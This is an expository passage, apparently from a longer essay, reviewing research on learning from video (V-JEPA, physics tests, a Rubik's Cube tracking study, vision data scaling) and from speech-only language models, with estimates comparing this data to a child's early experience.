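*V-JEPA*, a family of models from Meta, uses latent prediction. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, which learned without captions or other labels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training step of its successor:

1. Cut a clip into blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hide some of them.
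2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are their summaries.
3. A predictor receives these summaries and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' summaries.
4. A second encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the right answers. Its parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.
5. Gradient descent updates the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

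If the encoder gave every block the same summary, the predictor would always be right, but the model would learn nothing. The slow-moving average, which gradient descent doesn't update, prevents this in practice, though without a mathematical guarantee.

The method is attractive because the encoder can ignore details that nobody could predict. In an example from Assran and colleagues, it can represent a moving object's path without representing the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But V-JEPA makes a single prediction, so it can't represent both possibilities when a ball might bounce left or right. *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a different model despite its name, proposes predicting a probability distribution over summaries instead.

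### Why scale can't restore lost detail

Both methods throw information away, and a larger predictor can't get it back. Suppose a two-millimetre difference in position determines whether a cup at the edge of a table falls. If the encoder drops that difference, a cup that will fall and a cup that won't have the same summary, so the predictor must make the same prediction for both. If half of such cups fall, the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of falling, with an average loss of one bit per cup. More parameters or more clips can't reduce that loss, so it becomes part of the irreducible loss E in the scaling formula.

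The remedy is a different encoder, such as one that produces a larger summary or one trained to keep the missing detail. Later frames may also reveal that detail. Scaling up the encoder along with the predictor could help, but only if the encoder's training leads it to use the extra capacity for relevant details.

The two methods tend to lose different things. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) show this with artificial data in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*. Each observation had 102 numbers. Two formed a signal that moved predictably in response to known actions, and the other 100 were fresh noise at every step. Training an encoder only to reproduce the observation did not favour the signal, because all 102 numbers varied by about the same amount. The encoder captured the signal only when the summary was nearly as large as the observation. An encoder trained only on prediction captured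 the signal about a hundred times more accurately but lost almost everything else. Training on both goals, with a summary of 100 numbers, reproduced the observation nearly as well as the first method and made the next summary almost 50 times easier to predict.

In that experiment, everything unpredictable was worthless, which isn't always true of real video. Scardecchia and Yang cite reports that summaries learned through prediction alone lost background texture, the angle of a robot's gripper, and the arrangement of objects in front of a static background. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees with LeCun that exact pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but recommends reconstructing the frames to check what the summary has lost.

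### A million hours of video

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 without labels on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Its largest encoder had about a billion parameters. To test what the encoder had learned, they froze it and used labelled examples to train a small network, called a probe, to predict answers from the encoder's output.

V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, which tests whether a model can tell short actions apart by how things move. When predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7 for including the right action among its five best guesses, 44% better than the previous best. So a model can learn a good deal about motion and everyday behaviour without training on text.

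Scaling up improved results slightly. Using 22 million videos and images instead of 2 million raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. Increasing the model's size from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Longer clips and higher resolution brought the total gain to 4.0 points and the average to 88.2%. The researchers also influenced what the model saw by filtering the largest video collection to resemble the training sets of several of the tests. In a separate comparison, this filtering improved results by 1.4 points.

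Later work has greatly reduced the compute this kind of training needs. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) drops the predictor and the second encoder. Its model learns to give similar summaries to different crops of the same clip, while a second term in the loss forces the summaries to spread out, which provably rules out the loophole. During training, the model receives only 5% of the blocks in each clip. It matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with between a twentieth and a sixth of the compute, although both models learned from a small dataset in this comparison, not from a million hours of video. It was also nearly twice as accurate on motion as a model trained on still frames from the same videos, so something in the movement itself is useful to the learner.

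Another successor, V-JEPA 2.1, adds a loss on the visible blocks to the existing one on the hidden blocks. *Human-JEPA* (2026) credits this change with the model's more detailed summaries of each part of the picture. But more detail doesn't guarantee a better understanding of events. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that V-JEPA 2.1 did worse than V-JEPA 2 on two tests of reasoning about time when Meta connected each to a language model in the same way.

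### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A model trained only on silent video can't answer questions, because it has no words. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and trained the combination on 88.5 million captions, questions and answers. The version with an 8-billion-parameter language model scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a broad test of video understanding, but 44.5 on MVP, which gives credit only when the model answers correctly about both clips in a matched pair.

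Kim and colleagues found that such a combination can fail to use information that the video encoder captures. The task was to tell whether one copy of a clip was playing faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. A simple probe could read the answer from V-JEPA's summaries 87% of the time. But after ordinary training on captions and questions, the combined model was right 33.7% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. Captions rarely mention speed, so training had not required the language model to use that information.

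They then added clips that a program had reversed, mirrored, sped up or slowed down, so that the right answer depended on the change. These made up about 6% of the training examples, and accuracy on the speed questions eventually rose to 98.7%. A model with an encoder trained on still images and captions reached only 55.7% with the same extra examples. V-JEPA had learned something from video that the other encoder had not learned from images and captions. But expressing that knowledge in words required a language model already trained on text, as well as examples designed to draw it out.

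### Possible and impossible events

A model can learn to predict what usually happens next without learning what is impossible. Psychologists test infants by showing them an impossible event, such as an object passing through a wall, and timing how long they look. For a video model, researchers use prediction error as a measure of surprise. They show the model two matched clips, one possible and one impossible, and count the pair as correct if the impossible clip produces the larger error, so guessing would score about 50%.

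Earlier studies reported that V-JEPA models trained on large video collections are sensitive to such violations. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. On 2,048 pairs from the GRASP test, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, or to 57.8% when the training also used physical measurements over time. Adults would presumably find most of these pairs easy.

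A model may also score correctly for the wrong reason. A clip can have a higher total error because of a flicker in the background, far from the impossible event. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore checks whether the error rises at the time and place of the impossible event, for models trained on large video collections and for models trained on children's head-camera footage.

Probes give a better, though less certain, picture of what V-JEPA 2 has learned. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained several kinds of probe to read the answers to IntPhys2, another test of possible and impossible events. V-JEPA 2 scored only 41.2% with the simplest probe but 78.4% with one that could compare different moments, ahead of V-JEPA at 66.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 at 60.8%. Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 24 points, so the order of events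 mattered. VideoMAE, which learns by predicting pixels, scored 76.5%, so latent prediction alone can't explain V-JEPA 2's result. Every score is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only about 51 items, so a two-point gap would be a single item. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may have learned some of the physics itself.

### When a few millimetres decide the outcome

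Generative models face a harder test, because a video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video generators on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one picture, for example, a box sits far enough onto a table that it should stay there, and in the other it sits slightly too far over the edge and should fall. A model passes a pair only if it generates the right outcome for both pictures. Random guessing passes 25% of pairs, and a model that generates the same outcome for both pictures always fails.

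Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had the best pass rate, 18.3% averaged over real and simulated scenes. On the simulated scenes alone, no model passed more than 5.3%. When the prompt stated what would happen, the best score rose to 73.7%. So the generators could often depict the right outcome but usually couldn't predict it without being told. Larger models, newer versions and training designed for physics helped little.

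Luo and colleagues tested whether the models react to small changes but place the tipping point slightly wrong. They used rows of four pictures in which the box moves by equal steps and only the middle step changes the outcome. The generators changed their prediction about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. A vision-language model, which answers in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that mattered and 15% of those that didn't. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture came close to the true tipping point. When the researchers passed its measurements to a physics simulator, only 4 of 761 predictions changed. The picture therefore contained the information needed to predict the outcome, and the physics was easy once the agent had measured it.

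The test is strict. Some differences are tiny, people might miss a few of them, and a video whose outcome is unclear counts as wrong. The test also doesn't cover latent prediction models such as V-JEPA. But a lack of text doesn't easily explain the failures, since Google's Omni models learn from text too. The models seem to fail because their training doesn't put enough weight on the few pixels that decide the outcome.

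### The hidden side of a cube

Guo and colleagues studied the same weakness in a setting where they controlled everything. They trained models to predict videos of a Rubik's Cube two blocks wide, which has 24 stickers. The camera shows three faces, so only 12 stickers are visible at a time. Each video starts with a solved cube and shows nine turns in 3.3 seconds. The model gets the first picture and a written list of the turns. A sticker that moves to the back may return several turns later, so the model has to keep track of stickers that are out of view.

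There are 18 possible first turns and 15 for each later one, which gives about 46 billion sequences. Each model was trained on at most 8 million videos, and none of them showed any of the 100 test sequences, so a model couldn't pass the test by memorising sequences. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers have the right colour after a turn. The compressor preserved every sticker in all 100 test videos, so it didn't cause the models' mistakes.

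The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they could place its stickers correctly. In one example, a model with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days of training, but didn't get every sticker right after four turns until 0.57 PF-days, about 17 times as much training.

| Model | What it predicts | Compute (PF-days) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | Video, 9 turns | about 0.1 | 44.6% of frames |
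| 1 billion | Video, 9 turns | about 0.1 | 0.3% of frames |
| 1 billion | Video, 9 turns | 3.14 | 83.7% of frames |
| 550 million | Video, 9 turns | 1.33 | 67.1% of frames |
| 20 million, also trained on sticker colours | Video, 9 turns | 0.0445 | 67.3% of frames |
| 2.8 million, one state at a time | Sticker colours, 20 turns | about 0.008 | 94.0% after the last turn |
| 2.8 million, all states at once | Sticker colours, 20 turns | about 0.0004 | 99.9% after the last turn |

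At 0.1 PF-days of compute, the largest model had trained on far fewer videos than the 70-million-parameter model, which partly explains its poor start. Guo and colleagues used the same step size in gradient descent for every model, which they chose in trials with a 35-million-parameter model. Large models usually need smaller steps, so a smaller step size might have helped the largest one. With enough training, it overtook the others.

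The more troubling result is that loss was a poor guide to tracking across models, although within a single model lower loss generally came with better tracking. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got only 3.7% of frames right, while the smaller model got 41.0%. Gwern's argument that removing the last bits of loss requires understanding may still hold, but here a model could reduce its loss considerably without getting to those bits.

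Several other results suggest that the hidden stickers are the difficulty. When a second view made all six faces visible, the share of frames a 270-million-parameter model got right rose from 34.7% to 93.4%. Its accuracy after the ninth turn rose from 1% to 88%. In a separate check, a model made the requested ninth turn correctly about 81% of the time, but all the visible stickers were right only 0.3% of the time, so it was usually applying the correct turn to a cube whose stickers were already wrong.

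The tiny models in the last two rows of the table also saw only 12 stickers, so they had to remember the hidden ones too. They worked with colours as symbols rather than pictures, and the better of them used less than a seven-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter run. The rules of the cube are therefore easy for a network to represent and learn. The main difference is probably that every wrong sticker counts fully in the symbolic model's loss, while a video model's loss also covers edges, shadows and motion.

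Guo and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers as well as the video, and to use its own colour predictions when drawing. On the same 3 million videos, this supervision raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%, matching the 550-million-parameter model with a thirtieth of the compute. Training on the intermediate state helped a great deal, as worked examples do in text, but nobody has a list of the equivalent hidden facts for ordinary video.

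This result is mixed evidence on premise 2. The billion-parameter model learned to track hidden stickers from video without any labels for them. Training used about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 10^26 FLOP in a very large training run. Scaling up worked, but only on one cube with fixed lighting and an unlimited supply of videos, and the model still got one frame in six wrong. A kitchen has many more objects that go out of sight, and most of them aren't limited to a cube's 18 fixed moves.

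### Vision needs more data than language

If learning from video is slow, the amount of video needed matters a great deal. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on a mixture of text, video and captioned images. For each compute budget, they found the model size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss, once for language and once for vision. The best amount of data, D, grew with compute, C, as follows:

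- for language, D grows like C^0.53 and the number of parameters like C^0.47;
- for vision, D grows like C^0.63 and the number of parameters like C^0.37.

Ten times the compute therefore calls for 3.4 times as much text and a model 3 times larger, or 4.3 times as much visual data and a model 2.3 times larger. This difference compounds as models grow. If one model has to learn both, the ratio of visual data to text should be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A developer must then either give the model too little visual data or train it on far more text than it needs.

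A network that uses only a few of its parts for each token reduces the problem. The data exponents for such networks were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio rises about tenfold at a trillion parameters, instead of 51-fold.

These exponents depend on the training setup. Tong and colleagues measured the vision loss on captioned still images, and their models received pictures through an existing encoder that had learned from captions. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used models that take images as input but predict only text, and found data exponents of about 0.35 for plain text and 0.31 to 0.38 for text that accompanies images. The finding that vision needs more data than language therefore applies to models that must predict visual input, as a learner trained on video would.

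### Whether seeing helps with language

Adding video to a model's training text had little effect on its language ability in an experiment by Tong and colleagues, though one might expect an improvement if video taught abstract ideas. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video without captions. The second predicted held-out web text slightly better, but did slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from its training text. Video did help with questions about images. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of other material, including plain video, answered them better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

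In a cleaner test, Wu, Wu and colleagues (*More Than Seeing*, October 2026) trained pairs of models on identical text, some of which came with images. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length. The largest models had 3 billion active parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens.

On plain text, the two kinds of model had almost exactly the same loss at every compute budget, differing by 0.006% on average and never by more than 0.13%. Their average scores on general language tests were also close. But the images did help models predict the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew with compute, from about 3% to 8%.

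Spatial reasoning was the exception. On problems that described a layout entirely in words, the largest model trained with images scored 44.3%, compared with 39.9% for its text-only counterpart. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning. On puzzles about stacking blocks, the model trained with images solved 27.6%, and the text-only model solved 21.0%. This is good evidence that what a model learns from pictures can carry over to problems in words. But the text-only model learned most of the same spatial reasoning, and the benefit of images didn't extend much to language as a whole.

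In their July study, Wu and colleagues had estimated that a model trained on both captioned images and text needs 5% to 17% more compute than one trained on text alone to predict plain text equally well, depending on the share of image data.

### From moving objects to abstract thought

These experiments tested whether vision improves language in a model already trained on plenty of text. A learner with only video might learn from it some things that another model gets from text, but none of these studies trained such a learner and tested it on abstract problems. Their results suggest that watching events mostly teaches motion and layout. Ideas such as debt, proof or next Thursday have no particular look, and people handle them mainly through language.

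But video contains language too, as speech and as writing in subtitles, on blackboards and in books. In principle, a video of every page in a library would contain all the text that a text model is trained on. So the fact that abstract thought is invisible doesn't by itself make premise 3 false. The difficulty lies in how to get a learner to extract the words and how many resources that would take.

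Video resolution is often too low for a model to read text. A page of 3,000 characters in a frame of 256 by 256 pixels leaves about 22 pixels for each character, less than a five-by-five square. Even when the words are legible, training does little to reward reading them. Whether a slide reads "is" or "is not" affects a tiny part of the picture, and a generative model can lower its loss faster by improving everything else. A latent prediction model can't easily predict the exact wording of a hidden sentence until it can read, so its encoder may discard the words as unpredictable detail. A model that could already read would have less trouble, because the visible words would help it predict the hidden ones. It isn't clear how a video-only learner would begin learning to read.

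Video also takes far more tokens than text to convey the same words. A lecturer says perhaps 150 words a minute, or about 200 text tokens. V-JEPA 2's method of dividing up video would turn the same minute, at 256 by 256 pixels and four frames per second, into about 31,000 tokens, most of which would represent the lecturer and the room.

Speech takes much less data than video. At telephone quality, a second of sound takes 64,000 bits, about 4% of a single uncompressed colour frame of that size. V-JEPA 2 doesn't use the soundtrack, so it missed most of the language in its million hours of video.

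## What models learn from speech recordings

A speech-only language model learns language from recordings, without any text. It is the most direct test so far of whether a machine could learn a language by listening, as children do before they can read. Speech avoids one problem of video, because words shape most of the audio signal but only a small part of the picture. Speech-only models could also work for languages that have no written form.

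### From sound to units and back

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, describe the standard design:

1. An encoder turns the recording into 25 frames per second, each a list of numbers. It learned to do this through self-supervised prediction, by filling in hidden stretches of sound.
2. A clustering program sorts the frames into 500 groups of similar sounds and replaces each frame with the number of its group, called a unit.
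3. A transformer predicts the next unit from the earlier ones, just as a text model predicts the next token.
4. A vocoder, another network, turns the predicted units back into sound.

In a simplified example of the clustering, two numbers describe each frame, and unit 17 is centred on (1, 0) and unit 402 on (0, 1). A frame at (0.9, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.05 from the first centre and 1.45 from the second, so the clustering assigns it to unit 17. A recording of the word "dogs" might become 17, 17, 402, 402, 88. Many systems then merge the repeats, which leaves 17, 402, 88.

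Units make speech look much like text to the model, and they remove most of the differences between voices. But as with video, the model can't recover anything that the units leave out. Keeping more detail can also make the model worse at grammar. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that used 12.5 units per second with one that used 100, where the extra units recorded the speaker's voice and other acoustic detail. The more detailed version scored 50.9% on a grammar test, compared with 58.6% for the other, and guessing would give 50%. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the more detailed version covered only an eighth as much speech, which may explain part of the drop.

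Some models don't use units. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes one that represents sound by its strength in 80 frequency bands, measured 80 times per second. The model receives 10 seconds of speech and generates the next 30 seconds from random noise, as video generators do.

### Testing grammar without text

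A model that has never seen text can't answer written questions. Researchers instead play it two recordings and check which one it considers more probable. There are four common tests:

- **Words:** a real word against an invented one that sounds like English, such as "brick" and "blick".
- **Grammar:** a correct sentence against a slightly different incorrect one, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat".
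- **Topic:** a five-sentence story with its real ending, against the same story with an ending taken from a different one.
- **Story sense:** the real ending against one that stays on topic but makes less sense.

The model usually scores a recording by the average log-probability it assigns to each unit, so longer recordings aren't at a disadvantage. Guessing gives 50% on all four tests. Cuervo and Marxer cite human scores of 90.2% on the topic test and 79.9% on the story-sense test.

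In these tests, a model only has to choose between two recordings, so it could do well on them and still be unable to produce a minute of coherent speech.

### The first measurement of the gap

Cuervo and Marxer trained over 50 speech-only models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on a collection of 160,000 hours of English speech. They compared these models with Pythia, a family of text models. For both kinds of model, test scores rose as a power of the training compute C before levelling off. Grammar scores grew as C^0.066 for text but only as C^0.021 for speech.

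Ten times the compute therefore multiplies a text model's grammar score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. To get the same improvement, a speech model needs its compute multiplied by

10^(0.066/0.021) = 10^3.14 ≈ 1,400

The corresponding figure is about 36 for topic and 500 for story sense. The gap compounds, so where a text model needs 100 times the compute, a speech model needs about 1.9 million times.

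The best speech model scored 61.3% on grammar, while the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 80.0%. If the power law continued to hold, a speech model would need about 320,000 times as much compute to match Pythia's score, or roughly 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A very large training run could use that much. But Cuervo and Marxer also found that data and model size should grow in equal proportion, so the run would use over 500 times as many training units as their best model did.

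The exact size of the gap is open to doubt. It may be smaller than it looked, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same maximum step size in gradient descent for every model, and Ramapuram and colleagues point out that fixed settings like this tend to scale badly. Cuervo and Marxer also give two reasons it may be larger. Scores level off as they approach their limit, and the Pythia models had trained on more text than was efficient for their size, which makes text look less efficient than it is.

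Their models also relied partly on text, since nearly half of the 160,000 hours consisted of simple written stories read aloud by a computer voice. Models trained on these stories did better on tests of topic and story sense than models trained on the same amount of audio from audiobooks. Cuervo and Marxer suggest that this is because an audiobook's plot runs over many pages, while their models could take in only about a dozen sentences at a time.

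### Apple's larger test

In Apple's April 2026 study, Ramapuram and colleagues investigated whether continuous sound would scale better than units. For the scaling analysis, they collected 7 million hours of conversation, keeping only recordings longer than five minutes that were at least 99% English. They trained models with up to 11.5 billion parameters at ten compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, and adjusted the training settings for each model's size.

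The loss followed a scaling law. So did a measure of how closely the generated speech matched real speech in the frequency of short sequences of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Models quickly learned to produce clean-sounding audio. But on two automatic ratings of the content, the fitted curves levelled off below the ratings for real speech, no matter how much compute was added. Ramapuram and colleagues warn that this plateau depends on having chosen the right formula for the curve.

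They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of unfiltered conversation. It could take in five minutes of speech and generate the next minute. The model produced expressive conversation between several speakers in several languages, but it still couldn't stay coherent for long, even with some indirect help from text. That help came from extra input supplied by the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which had learned from recordings paired with text.

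The larger model did reach a loss of 0.0047, below the 0.0055 that the scaling law had given as irreducible. The 0.0055 was therefore a limit of the earlier design rather than of speech itself.

Ramapuram and colleagues estimate, from tests of words, grammar and meaning, that current speech-only systems have the language skill of a three- to four-year-old. The comparison is loose because a child of that age can hold a conversation, which the tests don't require. They conclude that further scaling is impractical with current compute and available speech, unless researchers find a new way to represent or model speech, or add text. Their evidence supports this well for the designs they tried, but it doesn't rule out a better design.

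### How few words an hour holds

The low density of words in audio illustrates the data problem. People say about three words per second in conversation, or about four text tokens. Apple's representation uses 80 frames for the same second, so the model has to process about 20 times as many steps to get the same words.

Seven million hours sounds like an enormous amount, but it contains fairly little language:

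7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 tokens ≈ 10^11 text tokens

Chinchilla trained on 14 times as many. A large modern text dataset might hold 15 trillion tokens, and to match that in speech would take

15 trillion ÷ (3,600 × 4) ≈ 1 billion hours

That is nearly 120,000 years of continuous talk, and it isn't clear that so much usable speech exists. The estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed speaking rate. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.32 seconds of speech per text token in their data. That rate would reduce the estimate for the 7 million hours to about 80 billion tokens.

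Apple's scaling law also suggests that data would run out before compute. It estimates that the best amount of data grows as C^0.41, where C is training compute. At that rate, the 7 million hours would be enough for a training run of about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a small fraction of the 10^26 FLOP that a very large run uses. Manakul and colleagues found that the best amount of data grows even faster in their unit-based models, as C^0.58.

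Speech also covers fewer subjects. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues sorted samples of text and speech into 64 subject areas. Web text was spread widely across them, while two of the largest public speech collections were concentrated in a few. More hours of similar speech would add little about subjects covered mainly in writing.

### Syllable-sized units

One remedy is to use longer units. In *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) used an encoder that divides speech into four or five syllable-like pieces per second, close to the rate of text tokens. This cut their training data from 6.04 billion units to 1.24 billion, and training time from 8.5 hours to 3. The larger of their two models improved in grammar accuracy from 57.0% to 60.6%, and slightly in topic and story sense.

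The model's generated speech got worse, though. Lee and colleagues transcribed it and used a text model to measure how improbable the transcript was. This figure rose from 86 to 183.

Their models started from existing text models, so the experiment wasn't audio-only. But *ZeroSyl* (2026) reports finding syllable-sized units from sound alone and training language models on them more efficiently than on earlier units. In *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026), a speech-only model beat an earlier syllable-based one on grammar and topic but did worse at telling real words from invented ones. Longer units can blur small differences in sound, such as the one between "brick" and "blick".

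Shortening the sequence alone isn't enough. Cuervo and Marxer merged common runs of units into longer ones, which shortened their data by about 40%, but test scores then improved more slowly with compute. Longer units only save compute and let a model take in a longer stretch of conversation. They don't increase the number of words in an hour of speech.

### Several descriptions of the same sound

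The best speech-only results come from a model that Meta published in November 2026, seven months after Apple's study. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) argue in *GSLM2* that a single series of units can't preserve both fine differences in sound and broader patterns of meaning. They take units from six of their encoder's 12 layers. Units from the earlier layers work best for words and grammar, and those from the later layers for topic. The language model receives all six series together, and the design doesn't require text.

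The largest version, with 6.5 billion parameters, was trained on 6 million hours of conversation. It scored 72.9% on grammar, compared with 59.9% for the speech-only version of Moshi, an earlier model of similar size trained on 7 million hours. It scored 90.5% on topic, about the same as people, but only 63.2% on story sense, where people score about 80%.

Higuchi and colleagues also trained text models on transcripts of the same recordings, which is a much fairer comparison than one with Pythia. To match the text model, a speech model would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much data with the older encoder, but needs about 100 times as much with the new design. So Apple was right that a new representation could help, and researchers soon developed one.

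The transcripts of 6 million hours of speech come to about 10^11 tokens. If the trend held, the speech model would need about 100 times as much speech, or 600 million hours, to match a text model trained on those transcripts. The speech model also used five times as much compute as the text model.

The comparison shows that sound is only part of the difficulty. With 60,000 hours of speech, or about a billion text tokens, both models scored low on story sense (57.6% for the speech model and 54.6% for the text model) because they had too little language to learn from. On a harder test of agreement between words, such as "the strategist analyzes" against "the strategists analyzes", the text model scored 85.4% and the speech model 69.9%. *SpidR* (2025), which introduced the older encoder, had also found that text models trained on the same books did better and improved faster with scale.

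Higuchi and colleagues had their models continue real recordings for up to 10 seconds, and an AI judge rated the speech model trained on 60,000 hours slightly above its text counterpart. Ten seconds is too short to show whether the model can stay coherent over several minutes, which Apple's model failed to do.

### Mixing text with speech

The other main remedy is to add text, which means the model no longer learns from audio alone. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) start with a trained text model and give it sequences that switch between text and speech. In "the cat sat on the mat", for example, "the cat" might appear as text, "sat on" as speech units and "the mat" as text again. To predict what comes next, the model has to connect the sounds with what it learned about the words from text.

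Starting from a trained text model greatly reduces the speech needed. At a budget of 2 × 10^20 FLOP, the best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Under Cuervo and Marxer's scaling law for speech-only models, the optimal choice would be a much smaller model trained on 72 billion tokens. The budget excludes the compute used to train the original text model, so the total saving is smaller than it appears.

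The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests. The first four systems received the test sentences as audio, and Pythia received them as text.

| System | Text in training | Grammar | Topic | Story sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer, 823 million parameters | None directly, but some speech was read from text | 61.3 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| Higuchi and colleagues, 6.5 billion | None | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |
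| Lee and colleagues, 0.5 billion | Started from a text model | 60.6 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 7 billion | Started from a text model and mixed in text | 59.8 | 88.3 | 66.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Text only | 80.0 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| People | | | 90.2 | 79.9 |

Training on text seems to help most with story sense, which depends on knowing how everyday events usually go. It helps much less with spoken grammar, where the new speech-only model does much better than the mixed one. Even for story sense, much of the text model's knowledge doesn't carry over to speech. On a version of the test with four different voices, Maimon and colleagues' model scored 60.3% when listening, while the text model it started from scored 75.1% when reading.

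How developers add the text also matters. Manakul and colleagues trained a model from scratch on speech together with its transcripts. It learned to transcribe speech and read text aloud, but its score on spoken grammar stayed close to chance. In a later comparison, models that started from a text model kept more written knowledge than models trained from scratch, but at 1.7 billion parameters their transcription error rate was 17.3%, compared with 7.0% for training from scratch.

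Cuervo, Seto and colleagues trained a speech model to make the same predictions from a recording as a text model made from the transcript. They used about 140,000 hours of natural speech, plus a small amount of computer-read text on subjects where the two models disagreed most. The speech model, which has 7 billion parameters, answered 75.4% of spoken questions correctly across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The original text model scored about 81.6% on the written questions.

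A simpler system, which used a speech recogniser to transcribe the questions for the same text model, got 79.4% right and did better than the trained speech model. So the recordings contained nearly everything that a model needed to answer the questions if it had already learned about the world from text. Speech-only models also have to learn about the world from recordings, and so far they have had far fewer words to learn from.

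## What a child's experience does and does not show

Speech-only models have been trained on too few words to learn much about the world, yet a child learns to talk from far fewer. By the age of four, most children can follow a conversation, retell a story, find a hidden toy and carry a cup across a room. This shows that a physical system can become competent at perception, language and everyday physical skills after a few years of experience, so no theorem about the difficulty of learning can rule it out.

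The scope of the proof depends on what the child had to work with, which included more than sight and sound. A child also touches things, and learns what a cup does by dropping it. Adults point, answer questions and correct mistakes. The child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Premise 3 removes touch, action and most of the teaching, and engineers would have to replace the brain's evolved design. The premise could still be true, but a child isn't an example of it. A four-year-old also lacks the competence of a typical adult, and expert work takes many more years, a lot of them spent reading.

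### Hours, words and bytes

A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year, as Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*.

Estimates of the words a child hears vary more. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite 2 to 7 million a year, or 8 to 28 million by age four. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the psychologist Michael Frank puts the upper limit at roughly 30 to 40 million by age three. The blog post *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberate overestimate of 105 million by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times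 that overestimate.

By LeCun's estimate, a child's eyes receive 10^14 bytes in four years, which is more data than a large language model receives in training. His figure works out to 1.7 million bytes per waking second. The model's 15 trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes per token, come to 6 × 10^13 bytes. The 30 million or so words the child hears would take up only about 2 × 10^8 bytes as text.

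Most of the visual bytes are redundant, though. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) measured how redundant, using a network that predicted a video frame from another frame less than half a second earlier. Giving the network 10% of the later frame's patches as well cut its error on the remaining patches by 90%. Together with the earlier frame, that small sample was enough to predict most of what had changed, mainly how the camera and objects had moved.

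Redundancy in video is useful for learning, since the regularities that make a video compressible are the same ones a predictor learns. But a byte count doesn't measure how many regularities there are or whether they matter. An hour of looking at wallpaper takes as many raw bytes as an hour of watching someone cook. The count also doesn't reflect how the child got the data. A baby who is curious about the back of a toy can turn it over to look, but a recording of someone else's experience may never include that view.

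### Learning words from one child's camera

Researchers can test part of premise 3 directly by training models on what children see and hear. The first widely used recordings, SAYCam, come from cameras that three children wore on their heads for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Vong and colleagues trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of one child's recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period, to test whether it could learn what words refer to.

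The data were 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks, such as "you need a spoon". One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each remark. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the remark had occurred together, and less alike when they hadn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the numbers for the word become more like those for pictures of balls.

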